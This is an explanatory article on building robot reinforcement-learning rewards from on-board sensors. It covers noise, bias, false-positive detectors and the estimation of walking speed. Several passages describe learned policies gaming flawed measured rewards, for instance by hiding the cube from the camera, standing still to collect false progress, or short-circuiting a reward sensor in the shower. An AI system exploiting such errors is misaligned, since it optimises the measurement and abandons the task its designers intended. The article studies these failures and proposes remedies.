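# Turning a task into a reward a robot can compute from its own sensors

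## What a robot can measure about its task

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the outcome with a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score over time. In a video game, the score is already in the computer's memory. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a physical robot has no such score, so somebody has to write a rule that computes one. On real hardware, that rule can use only sensor data, such as joint angles, accelerations and camera pixels. The person writing it starts with a task concept, such as "walk forward" or "the block is lifted". Ibarz and colleagues regard turning this concept into a number as a hard perception problem in its own right.

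### The basic terms

Take an arm that has to lift a block. The state is everything about the arm and its surroundings that matters for what happens next, whether or not anyone can measure it: the joint angles and speeds, but also where the block lies and how slippery it is. The observation is what the sensors report at one time step. The action is the command that goes to the motors, and the policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The reward function is the rule that gives the learning robot a number, the reward, at each time step. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

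G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is weighted at about 37%. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return.

Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2018) that, in practice, a robot receives only a partial view of the state, as a vector of readings. This is called partial observability. Textbooks often start with a learner that receives the whole state. The standard model of partial observability adds one function, o = O(s), which turns a state s into an observation o. If two states produce the same o, nothing computed from o alone can tell them apart, though a history of observations sometimes can.

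*Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (Kimoto, Yamano and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, a simulated swimming snake robot about a metre and a half long. At each step, its sensors supply the joint angles, joint speeds, motor torques and the rotation rate of the head, which together with the previous command make 31 numbers. The sensors do not measure the fluid's viscosity or the robot's speed through the fluid, both of which determine how well it swims. The speed is not easy to calculate either, because the calculation needs the fluid's resistance, which depends on the viscosity.

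Yet forward speed is the main term in the snake's reward, with a weight of 10, compared with 0.08 or less for the ongoing penalties on movement and effort. This causes no problem in simulation, because the physics engine stores the speed. A real snake with the same sensors would have no speed value from which to compute the reward.

Partial observability limits the policy, which has to choose actions on incomplete information, and on hardware it also limits the reward. Kimoto and colleagues measured the effect on the policy in simulation. A learner with access to viscosity and speed during training reached an average cumulative reward of about 170, while one restricted to the sensors levelled off at about 50. Both learners' rewards used the simulator's exact speed. On hardware, the robot learns from a measured reward, computed from incomplete observations, which may differ from the reward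 the designer intended.

### What the common sensors give

Joint encoders measure the angle of each joint. Successive angles give joint speeds, and angles plus the known lengths of the links give the position of the hand. The UR5, the six-joint industrial arm that Mahmood and colleagues used, outputs angles, velocities, target accelerations and motor currents for every joint. These readings describe the arm thoroughly but not the objects on the table. A robot with a second arm can track an object by holding it. In one experiment that Ibarz and colleagues describe, a robot learned to put a wooden shape into a shape-sorting cube while holding the cube in its other hand, so the cube's position was available to the learning algorithm throughout.

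Inertial units contain accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rate of rotation. The robot can use gravity to work out which way is down, so these units are good for detecting whether it is upright or falling. They do not measure position or speed.

Force and touch sensors show that something is pressing on the robot and how hard, but not what it is. A fingertip pressing on the block can produce the same force as one pressing on the table.

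Cameras capture far more information than any of these, but in a less usable form. One policy in a recent hardware study used greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains 4,096 brightness values, none of which is the position of a cube. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) points out that camera images and joint angles do not directly provide the poses of objects. Another program has to extract them. Ibarz and colleagues argue that building a vision system by hand just to compute the reward partly defeats the purpose of learning from images.

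Range finders use infrared, sound or laser to measure the distance to the nearest surface in some direction, but they do not identify the surface. Cheap infrared ones estimate distance from the strength of the reflected light, so a dark wall can appear farther away than a white one at the same distance because it reflects less light.

### How a reading and a concept come apart

The examples below use round numbers for illustration.

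- Random noise: a robot stands still 20 cm from a wall, and three successive range readings come out at 19, 21 and 20 cm.
- Constant offset: an encoder at the shoulder has its zero one degree off, so the fingertip of an arm 80 cm long is always about 14 mm from where the software places it.
- Drift: a program adds up accelerations to get speed, and the accelerometer has a small steady error of 0.01 m/s². After a minute the calculated speed is wrong by 0.6 m/s, and a robot standing still appears to be strolling.
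- Delay: a camera image is a tenth of a second old by the time the reward function uses it, and a ball rolling at 1 m/s has moved on by 10 cm.
- A quantity no sensor measures: the forward speed of a legged robot. Feet slip and leave the ground, so joint angles do not translate into distance the way wheel turns roughly do.
- An object out of view: a gripper closes over a cube and hides it from the overhead camera, at the very moment when "grasped" becomes the question.
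- Different situations with the same reading: a gripper's encoder stops short of fully closed because a cube is between the fingers, or because one finger has caught on the edge of the bin.

Noise, offset, drift and delay are errors of accuracy, and better hardware or careful calibration reduces them. Reducing one can increase another. For example, averaging many readings reduces noise but adds delay. The other entries would remain even if the sensor were perfectly accurate. If the speed is missing or the cube is hidden, the designer needs a different sensor or a state estimate, which is a guess calculated from present and past observations. Each kind of error also harms learning in a different way.

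Sometimes a sensor is broken. One of the wheeled robots in the study by Mahmood and colleagues had two wall sensors that always read zero. To the researchers' surprise, this did not seem to hurt learning, possibly because the robot still had four other sensors, placed symmetrically. It probably helped that the reward, which was for driving forward as fast as possible, came from a different reading. A policy can learn to work around a dead sensor in its input, but if the reward had depended on that sensor, the fault would have changed what the robot was learning to do.

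### Docking on a charger

Docking should be easy to measure, because the robot has a sensor for it. Mahmood and colleagues set this task for the Create 2, the hobbyist version of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner. The robot has 30 seconds to drive onto a charging station in the middle of one wall of an arena about 90 by 75 cm.

Even docking needs a careful definition, because a robot that bounces back off the station can have the charging signal on briefly without docking. Mahmood and colleagues count the robot as docked when the charging signal is active and the robot's internal controller is in a passive mode, in which it ignores outside commands to the wheels. The controller enters this mode a moment after the signal comes on, and only if the signal stays on. A robot that arrives at an angle will hardly ever trigger the signal properly, so it has to line up first and slow down at the end.

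The controller sends out a packet of sensor data every 15 milliseconds, and the learning program acts every 45 milliseconds, so each step covers three packets. At each step the reward is

R = τ(150X + 10Y + 5Z + 4V)

where τ is the length of a step, 0.045 seconds. Multiplying by τ means that one can read the weights as points per second. The four letters stand for four kinds of reading.

| Reading | How it enters the reward | What it indicates about "docked" | Where it falls short |
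|---|---|---|---|
| Charging signal, on or off | X: weighted average over the last three packets, the newest counting most; up to 150 points per second | Electrical contact with the station | Also on during a bounce |
| Two bump sensors | Y: minus one for each sensor that fired in the last three packets; down to −20 points per second | The robot has hit something, which usually means a bad approach | Does not identify what the robot hit |
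| Forward distance | Z: average over the last three packets | The robot is driving forward | Counts movement towards any wall, and is zero once the robot has docked |
| Infrared receivers for the station's beams | V: weighted sum of nine on/off values, averaged over the last 20 packets; up to about 18 points per second | The robot faces the station squarely | Can be high without any contact |

The infrared weights favour the left receiver picking up the station's left beacon and the right receiver picking up the right one, which happens when the robot points straight at the station. Averaging over 20 packets, or 0.3 seconds, reduces noise but adds delay. At the robot's top speed of 150 mm/s, the average lags about 2 cm behind the robot.

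The reward and the policy use different sets of readings. The policy's 20 inputs include readings from six infrared wall sensors, which play no part in the reward. Forward distance earns reward but is not among those inputs. This is often sensible, since a reading can be useful for steering but useless for judging success.

Of the four, only the charging signal relates directly to docking. The others guide a robot that has not yet found the station. But the formula omits the passive mode, which is half of the definition of docking, so a robot that touches the station and bounces off still earns points, a false positive. A single packet with the charging signal on adds between 1.1 and 3.4 points, depending on where in the step it falls. A full step of perfect alignment adds less, at most 0.8.

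This difference between the measured reward and the intended one does little harm, because of how the designers weighted the terms. A docked robot stays on the station and keeps collecting 150 points a second until the episode ends. X can never exceed 1, so a robot that keeps bouncing gets less from the charging term than one that stays put. The alignment bonus is too small to change this, because thirty seconds of facing the station perfectly would add about 546 points, less than four seconds of charging. Mahmood and colleagues ran two learning experiments on the task with TRPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and the robot learned to dock quite often, though not smoothly. Few tasks provide a signal like charging on which to base a reward.

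### When the problem arises

A simulator has to compute the state to run, so a reward function inside it can look up the positions of the station and the robot, with no noise and nothing out of view. A policy that learns entirely in simulation and then runs unchanged on the robot needs no reward there. The robot needs a reward it can compute from its own sensors when it learns on hardware from the start, continues learning there after simulation, or has to be scored there.

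In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it to a target, and the attempt counts as a success if the cube comes within 5 cm of the target. A simulator already has the cube's position and can compute this distance by subtraction, but on a real table the cube's position must first be measured.

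For years, researchers usually measured how well a robot did a task by adding instruments. Ibarz and colleagues list an inertial unit that measured a door's angle for a door-opening task and a motion capture system, with cameras around the room, that measured a four-legged robot's walking speed. Such instruments work in a laboratory but are hard to set up in somebody's kitchen. Zhu and colleagues argued that a robot meant to keep learning in ordinary surroundings must get its reward from its own sensors (on-board sensing).

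In one simulated task, a robot hand had to move an object to a given pose. The learner needed about 200,000 samples to reach a set level of performance with the true reward, computed from exact state, and about 700,000 with a reward learned from examples of success. These were easy conditions for both learners, since they had low-dimensional state as input and a reset after each attempt.

Learning on hardware is still worthwhile because simulators get contact and friction wrong. After training in simulation, the arm in the study by As and colleagues reliably found the cube but often failed to grasp it. About ten minutes of further learning on the real arm brought it to an almost perfect success rate. Ibarz and colleagues report an earlier grasping system that had a 70% success rate on real objects straight from simulation and 91% after 5,000 real grasps, a result that had previously taken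 more than 500,000.

Learning on hardware is still the exception. In most existing systems, learning happens entirely in a simulator or on a fixed set of demonstrations, according to As and colleagues, who carried out more than 100 training runs on three real robots. They write that learning online is "far from being the standard practice". They give no count, so the share is unknown, but they use the method themselves and have no reason to understate how common it is. An older survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), found that the more mature systems had often gone from simulation to the robot with no further training, and that learning in the real world was rare for mobile robots with arms.

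Large-scale random exploration in the physical world is still generally impractical, according to *Physical AI* (2026), because interaction is slow, resets are laborious, equipment wears, rewards are delayed and safety is a concern. People instead start from a policy that already partly works and improve it on the robot. The paper describes two systems that do this, HIL-SERL and VLAC, and both use trained models to judge how the task is going. HIL-SERL uses classifiers to supply the reward, while VLAC uses a vision-language model to estimate progress. The paper notes that such estimates need calibration against physical outcomes.

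## How errors in the readings change what is learned

A robot that learns on hardware maximises the measured reward, errors included. Some errors only slow learning, but others change which behaviour scores best. More training then makes the robot's behaviour worse, because the learning algorithm gets better at finding whatever the errors favour. Ranking policies by expected return, their average return over many attempts, distinguishes the two kinds of error. If the errors leave the ranking unchanged, the best policy on the measured reward is also the best on the intended one.

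The figures from here to the 20-step threshold example are arithmetic on assumed numbers and come from no experiment.

### Errors that cost only time

The measured reward at step t is the true reward plus an error, rₜ + eₜ. If the error averages zero whatever the robot does, the errors average out over many attempts, and each policy keeps the expected return it would have with perfect sensors. But the measured return varies more from one attempt to the next. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1 point per step, their sum over a 100-step attempt has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 points.

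Suppose one policy is truly 2 points better than another. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 1 point takes 200 attempts with each policy, or 2.2 hours in total at 20 seconds an attempt. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of attempts needed, which raises the time to almost nine hours. Learning algorithms have to average out the same noise, although they don't compare policies two at a time like this.

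A constant offset is harmless if all attempts last equally long. In the docking task, the attempt continues after the robot has docked, so an extra 0.1 points per step would add the same amount to every attempt. If the task instead ended on success, a robot that finished after 50 of 200 steps would miss out on 15 points from the offset, more than a success bonus of 10. A negative offset favours short attempts and can reward the robot for ending one early by falling over. Drift acts like an offset that grows, so it favours long or short attempts even more strongly.

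Delay is mostly harmless if every reading in the reward is equally old. The rewards then arrive late, which makes it harder to work out which action produced them, but all except the last few are unchanged. Mixing old and new readings is worse. If the reward compares the hand's present position with a rolling ball's position in an older camera image, the reward is highest when the hand trails behind the ball.

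A general bound also holds for attempts of fixed length. If the average error at each step is never more than ε in either direction, whatever the robot does, the measured reward can overrate one policy by at most ε per step and underrate the best one by at most ε. The policy that scores highest on the measured reward is therefore at most 2ε per step worse than the true best. With minus the distance as the reward and an average error below 1 cm, the loss is below 2 cm per step. Calibration can usually keep a joint encoder within such a bound, but a camera that has lost sight of the cube can be wrong by any amount.

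### Squared distance

A common reward for reaching a target is minus the squared distance to it. Let d be the true distance along one axis and e a zero-mean error with standard deviation σ. The squared measurement is

(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e²

On average the middle term is zero and the last one equals σ², so the expected measured value is d² + σ². The reward is therefore biased even though the reading it is computed from is correct on average.

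Suppose the penalty is the square of the cube's measured distance from the target, in centimeters. Zero-mean measurement error with standard deviation σ then adds σ² to the average penalty. If σ is the same everywhere, this is a constant offset, but σ often varies. For example, an overhead camera might locate the cube to within 1 cm in plain view, but only to within 3 cm when the gripper covers part of it. Taking these figures as σ, the average penalty is 0 + 9 = 9 with the cube exactly on target and partly covered. With the cube 2 cm off target and in plain view, it is 4 + 1 = 5. The robot gets a lower average penalty by leaving the cube in plain view off target, as long as it is less than √8, or about 2.8 cm, away.

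Using plain distance instead of squared distance hardly helps, since the break-even point only moves to about 2.4 cm. If the designer knows σ for each viewpoint, subtracting σ² from the squared measurement removes the bias. Otherwise, the designer can fix the problem by adding a second camera that the gripper does not block.

### Progress terms

A progress term pays for the reduction in distance from one step to the next. Summed over an attempt of n steps without discounting, the terms telescope: each distance in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels together with its error. What remains is

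(d₀ + e₀) − (dₙ + eₙ)

When the reward at each step is the change in a reading since the previous step, only the errors in the first and last readings affect the undiscounted total, however long the attempt, because the errors in between cancel. Discounting makes the cancellation incomplete, but at γ = 0.99 each error in between keeps a weight of at most 1%, and zero-mean errors still average out.

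Errors in successive readings no longer cancel if the designer sets negative progress to zero, for instance to avoid punishing a robot for backing up to get a better angle. The robot is then rewarded when jitter raises the measured progress but not penalized when jitter lowers it. Suppose the object is stationary and the readings have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The difference between two successive errors has a standard deviation of √2 cm, and its positive part averages √2/√(2π), or about 0.56 cm. At 30 readings a second for 20 seconds, this adds up to about 3.4 m of false progress.

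A robot that dribbles a ball 2 m into a goal at 20 cm/s scores after 10 seconds, which ends the attempt. It collects about 2.9 m of reward, of which 0.9 m is jitter. A robot that stands and watches the ball for the full 20 seconds collects 3.4 m. Standing and watching is therefore the best policy unless the bonus for a goal is large enough.

False progress is smaller when errors change slowly, falling to about 1.1 m if successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. The simplest fix is to count negative progress in the reward too. Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, penalise unwanted changes in a reading for a related reason, to stop a robot from earning reward by moving the reading back and forth. Another option is to give reward only when the measured distance reaches a new low for the attempt. With the motionless object, this cuts the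 false progress from 3.4 m to about 3 cm, but the policy then needs the lowest distance so far as an input. On a soccer robot, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, count progress only while the robot keeps the ball in view.

### Thresholds and repeated mistakes

Many success detectors apply a threshold, such as "the cube is within 2 cm of the target". If the cube is actually 3 cm away and the measurement error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the measured distance falls below 2 cm at 16% of steps. Over 20 steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive is 97%. If the first detection earns a bonus and ends the attempt, leaving the cube 3 cm away yields almost as much reward on average as placing it correctly.

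Tightening the threshold to 1 cm reduces the false positive rate to 2.3% per step, but the chance of at least one false positive over 20 steps is still 37%. Requiring three detections in a row with the original threshold works better. The probability that three given steps all produce false positives is 0.4%, and 20 steps contain 18 such runs, so the chance of a false success is at most about 7%. The rule also delays the detection of real successes. A cube 1 cm from the target triggers the original detector on 84% of steps, but on all three steps of a given run only 60% of the time.

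All this assumes that the errors are independent, but a robot's errors often are not. If the camera is slightly misaligned, the error is the same at every step, so the chance of a false positive is 16% whether there is one detection or three.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem in simulation. A reward machine is a reward rule written as a small flowchart, in which events such as "has gold" move the task from one stage to the next. In the paper's simplest task, a robot on a grid has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot tell gold from pyrite and knows only how likely each cell is to contain gold. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, a program that treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding it puts the probability of having gold at 51% after two digs and 97% after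 ten (1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs). The true probability stays at 30%, because digging again does not change whether the cell contained gold.

Policies that relied on this estimate dug in the same cell repeatedly. In a second task, a cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising. An earlier case study, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), instead rounded each estimate to yes or no. This worked when all the errors were small but failed whenever one exceeded the threshold.

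Modelling how the errors are correlated over time worked for Li and colleagues. In the larger tasks, they trained a neural network on whole histories to estimate the current stage of the task. With this estimate, the learner did about as well as one that received the true events. The network needed 2,000 labelled episodes per task, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps, and the learner received the true reward throughout training. A physical robot has no true reward to learn from. If it also computed its reward from the same faulty estimate, digging ten times in one cell would earn 97% of the bonus, so the incentive to repeat the mistake would be stronger than in these experiments.

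Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the flowchart itself from noisy event reports. Their method did about as well as handwritten flowcharts.

### Detectors with known error rates

Most of the theory starts from a simpler picture, in which the detector errs at fixed rates regardless of the situation. Let m be the rate at which it misses real successes and f the rate at which it reports false ones. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, show how to correct for both. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the learner replaces the detector's output with

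Suppose a detector misses a completed task with probability m and fires on an unfinished one with probability f, where m + f < 1. If the robot receives a reward of (1 − f) / (1 − m − f) when the detector fires and −f / (1 − m − f) when it does not, the expected reward is 1 when the task is done and 0 when it is not, the same as with an error-free detector.

If a detector misses 20% of successes (m = 0.2) and reports success in 10% of failures (f = 0.1), the corrected reward is 1.29 when it reports success and −0.14 when it doesn't. These rewards average 1 over real successes and 0 over real failures. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to the best policy with these rewards, but the rewards have higher variance. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m − f)², which is about two in this example and becomes infinite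 as m + f approaches 1.

The correction is not strictly necessary for a yes-or-no reward when attempts are of equal length. The raw detector output averages 0.8 for a success and 0.1 for a failure, so success still earns more on average. The correction matters when the length varies. Wang and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulated cart that earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. Their noise turned some of these points into −1. At a high noise setting, the learning algorithm DQN averaged 17 points with the raw rewards, 186 with rewards corrected using the known error rates, and 189 when it had to estimate the rates. The raw rewards probably did so badly because, once more than half the points turn negative, the average step loses points and the best policy is to drop the pole at once. Averaging the noisy rewards without correcting them generally failed too,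 because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

The gains varied more on Atari games. With an error rate of 30% and estimated rates, the average improvement over five games was 81%, but the score on one of them, Seaquest, fell from 409 to 262.

Estimating the error rates is the weak point for robots. Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote over repeated rewards for the same action in the same state. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state. Grouping similar states avoids this problem, but if the detector makes the same mistake every time in some situation, the majority vote will be wrong. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards by dividing them into intervals, and covers perturbations that change which policy is best.

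The quantity 1 − m − f also decides the outcome in a more recent analysis. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study language models that learn to write code, with imperfect tests as the source of reward. They call the quantity J and write it as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In their model, the share p of bad solutions changes over time as

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

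where η is the learning rate and σ here stands for the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad solutions die out however noisy the tests are. If J is negative, they take over, and at J = 0 nothing is learned. Experiments with a small language model and artificial noise reproduced the switch at zero.

Noise can slow learning by more than a constant factor. The failure rate p eventually falls as 1/t² over time t if the tests are perfect, but only as 1/t if they have any misses. Reducing the remaining failures tenfold then takes about ten times as long, instead of about three times. False positives alone do not have this effect.

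If every success leaves the cube 1 cm from the target and every failure leaves it 3 cm away, J for the 2 cm threshold is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, which looks acceptable. But this result assumes that all failures are equally likely to be misread as successes, and on a robot they seldom are. For example, a hypothetical detector might recognise 80% of real grasps and report a false one in 5% of ordinary failures, but in 90% of failures where the gripper hides the cube from the camera. If the gripper hides the cube in 2% of failures at the start, the overall false-positive rate is 6.7% and J is 0.73. However, hiding the cube brings an average reward of 0.9 per attempt, while grasping it brings 0.8. As the policy shifts towards hiding, the false-positive rate rises to 90% and J falls to −0.1. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and note that their equation then gives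 only the direction of learning at that moment. A high J measured before training is therefore weak evidence that the detector will stay reliable during training.

### Errors tied to particular situations

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts from the hidden-cube kind of error. In its model, the measured reward can differ from the true one in any way that depends on the state. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

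Without further assumptions, a robot with faulty reward readings cannot be guaranteed to learn its task well. For every world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which each true reward is one minus the original value and the sensor faults produce exactly the same readings. The robot cannot tell which world it is in, and what is good in one is bad in the other. In the worst case, any learner therefore has at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy.

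A learner can do badly even when faults are rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two faulty states, in which the robot can go anywhere and stay there, and the average regret reaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that could be faulty. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The result holds even if the learner knows about the faults and tries to maximise the true reward, because the robot can measure a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a faulty reading.

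One remedy is to judge the state from other viewpoints. If at most q viewpoints can be faulty, a majority vote among more than 2q of them gives the right answer, and so does a single viewpoint known to be reliable. For the hidden cube with one possible fault, this means three cameras, or one check after the gripper has moved out of the way. An occasional careful judgement by a person can also serve as the reliable check. The vote assumes that each fault affects only one viewpoint, so it would fail if a shiny cube caused the same error in every camera.

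The other remedy is quantilisation, in which the learner optimises less hard by picking at random among all the states with a high measured reward, instead of going to the highest. If 0.1% of states are faulty, the average regret is at most about 0.06. This guarantee holds only if at least half of the states that could be faulty have a true reward of at least one half, but high true rewards are usually rare in robot tasks. For example, if an arena has one charging station and several faulty spots that also produce a high reading, a random choice will mostly land on a faulty spot. Everitt and colleagues describe the general version of the method as unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs.

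| Error | Effect on learning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise in the reward, the same for all behaviour | Ranking unchanged; attempts needed grow with the square of the noise | More attempts, averaging, a better sensor |
| Constant offset or drift | Ranking unchanged if attempts are equally long; otherwise favours long or short ones | Calibration, attempts of fixed length |
| Delay | Mostly slower learning; a shifted goal if the reward mixes old and new readings | Compare readings taken at the same moment |
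| Noise that varies with viewpoint, in a squared distance | Favours clear views over correct positions | Subtract σ² for each viewpoint, add a camera |
| Jitter in a progress term without negative values | Pays for waiting | Keep negative progress, or pay only for new lows |
| Independent errors near a threshold | False successes accumulate over time | Require several detections in a row |
| Errors that persist from step to step | Repeated readings add little or no evidence | Use a different sensor or viewpoint, model the whole history |
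| Fixed rates of misses and false positives | Slower learning while J is positive, reversed learning when it is negative | Corrected rewards, if the rates are known |
| Large errors in situations the robot can bring about | The policy seeks out those situations | Judge success from an unaffected viewpoint, with occasional human checks |

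## Estimating the quantity the task names from on-board sensors

A legged robot has no sensor that measures the speed in "walk forward" or the ball's position in "the ball is in the goal". The designer can install an external instrument to measure the quantity or write a program that estimates it from the robot's existing sensors.

### Instruments in the room

Motion capture usually gives more accurate measurements than on-board sensors. But Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) decided against it in *Gait in Eight* because it is available only in a controlled laboratory, and they also wanted to train their four-legged robot on cobblestones.

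Inexpensive instruments can be enough. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to balance a sliding puck on a platform that stands on six soft, 3D-printed legs. A webcam films the platform from above. Software finds the puck by searching the image for a circle, and measures the platform's tilt from two printed markers, one at the top of the robot and one at the bottom. This gives the puck's position about 60 times a second, four times as often as the robot acts. The main term in the reward is the negative squared distance from the puck to its target. A squared distance favours positions that the camera sees clearly, but this should have little effect here because a camera above an open platform sees all positions about equally well.

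The webcam also keeps working when the robot's body changes. A leg used for about 80 hours measured 124 mm, compared with 136 mm for a new one, so a tilt calculated from the motor angles would have been wrong. Avtges and colleagues also cut through half of the legs with bolt cutters, and the robot learned to balance the puck almost as well as before.

*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a second robot as the measuring instrument. This "teacher" protects and guides a humanoid as it learns to walk at a precise speed, and the teacher's measurements stand in for quantities the humanoid can't measure itself, such as its speed across the floor. The setup doesn't need cameras on the walls, but the humanoid can learn only where the teacher can accompany it.

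An on-board estimate needs no installation and can be used wherever the robot goes. But it depends on an assumption about how the robot moves, which the robot's own behaviour can violate.

How much estimation a task needs depends on the reward. A bonus for finishing requires one judgement at the end, while a term that rewards getting closer requires the object's position at every step. Ibarz and colleagues found distance terms very effective for opening doors and inserting pegs, where the object's location was available during training, but hard to extend to many different manipulation tasks.

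A laboratory can also check the on-board estimates against an external instrument, then train the robot without that instrument. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, compared their on-board estimates with motion capture while a four-legged robot walked indoors. They found the turning rate very accurate and the speed acceptable. The position estimate drifted over several attempts but was good enough within each one. The robot then used these estimates to compute its own reward while learning on a lawn.

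### Walking speed from the legs

In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) computed the reward for walking from only joint encoders and inertial units. They used the same reward function for nine kinds of robot, most of them simulated, with two, three, four or six legs.

Their estimate relies on a foot that stands still. Let v be the velocity of the torso over the ground and r the position of the foot relative to the torso, which follows from the joint angles q and the lengths of the links. The foot's velocity over the ground has three parts:

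v_foot = v + ω × r + Jq̇

The first is the motion of the torso itself. The second, the cross product of the torso's rotation rate ω with r, is the motion the foot gets from the torso's rotation. The third comes from the moving joints: q̇ stands for the joint speeds, and J, the Jacobian, is the matrix that converts them into a velocity of the foot relative to the torso. If the foot is on the ground and does not slip, v_foot is zero, and

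v = −(ω × r + Jq̇)

The gyroscope supplies ω and the encoders supply q and q̇, so the robot can compute every term on the right-hand side. For example, if the torso is not rotating and a planted foot moves backward relative to it at 0.2 m/s, the torso is moving forward at 0.2 m/s.

The formula holds only for a foot on the ground. Averaging it over all the feet would give a mean of zero over each stride of steady walking, because each foot ends the stride where it began relative to the torso. Hafner and colleagues had no contact sensors, so they treat the lowest foot as the one on the ground.

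In practice the program does not use the Jacobian. It rotates the foot positions into level coordinates using the torso's measured roll and pitch, then divides the change in the lowest foot's position by the time step, 25 milliseconds. This covers every part of the formula except turning on the spot (yaw), which the program leaves out on the assumption that it is small. The angle turned in one time step is small, but the speed it adds at the foot is not always small. If the foot is 40 cm to one side of the torso's centre and the robot turns at 0.1 rad/s (about 6 degrees a second), the estimate is off by 4 cm/s. Left and right feet give opposite errors, so most of this cancels in an even gait.

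A slipping foot causes a worse error. If the torso moves forward at 0.2 m/s while the lowest foot slides backward over the floor at 0.1 m/s, the foot moves backward at 0.3 m/s relative to the torso, so the estimate is 0.3 m/s. A robot that stays in place while its feet slide backward at 0.3 m/s gets the same estimate. If it lifts each foot to bring it forward, the sliding foot remains the lowest one, so the error persists for as long as the robot keeps moving this way.

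### The walking reward

The estimate enters the reward in two places. The appendix of Hafner and colleagues gives the formula as

r_walk = r_torso + 0.5 r_feet + 0.1 r_up

Let s be the estimated torso speed in the desired direction, and u the average speed of all the feet over the ground in that direction. Each foot's speed over the ground is its speed relative to the torso plus the estimated speed of the torso. Then

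r_torso = min(ks, s)

r_feet = min(ku, u)

k = 1 − c(g, 0.5)

r_up = 1 − c(√(φ² + θ²), 0.4)

where g is the turning rate from the gyroscope in radians per second, and φ and θ are the roll and pitch angles in radians. The function c measures how far a value is from zero:

c(x, m) = tanh²(wx), with w = artanh(√0.95)/m

It equals 0 at x = 0 and 0.95 at x = m. A robot whose torso leans by 0.4 radians (23 degrees) therefore gets only 5% of the upright term, and one that turns at 0.5 rad/s gets only 5% of its reward for forward speed. Without the minimum, a robot walking backward, whose speed is negative, could shrink its penalty by spinning.

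The feet term encourages the robot to swing its legs forward, which Hafner and colleagues found made learning more robust and efficient. Over a whole stride the feet travel as far as the torso, so u averages to s. An upright robot that walks straight at speed s therefore earns about 1.5s + 0.1 per step, and one that stands still earns 0.1. At a true speed of 0.2 m/s the reward is 0.40, but the slipping foot raises it to 0.55, the same as for walking at 0.3 m/s without slipping.

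The robot therefore gets the same reward for a false speed estimate as for actually moving at that speed. Whether it learns to produce false estimates depends on whether they are easier to produce than real speed. On a floor with good grip, a foot that pushes backward tends to move the body, so walking is the easy way to raise the estimate.

### What the robots learned

The real robot, a six-legged kit with two legs removed, learned from scratch to walk forward at about 0.3 m/s. This took about 130 attempts of 20 seconds each, or some 40 minutes of interaction, and about two hours including resets. The simulated version needed 160 attempts and reached 0.62 m/s. In a longer run, the real robot learned six tasks together (walking forward, walking backward and lifting each of its four feet) in 225 attempts, where separate training would have taken 460.

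This is good evidence that the reward works on hardware, but it comes from one run per experiment. Hafner and colleagues also do not say how they measured the 0.3 m/s. If the figure came from the same leg-based estimate, any slipping will have inflated it.

They also tested the assumptions in simulation on pedestals of random height, where the lowest foot may hang over a gap while a higher one carries the weight. With the reward unchanged, two-legged robots coped with height differences of about 1 cm, the four-legged one with 4 cm and the six-legged one with 20 cm. The four-legged robot mostly got stuck by its hind feet. This seems to be at least as much a problem of walking blind as of the reward, but the experiment did not separate the two.

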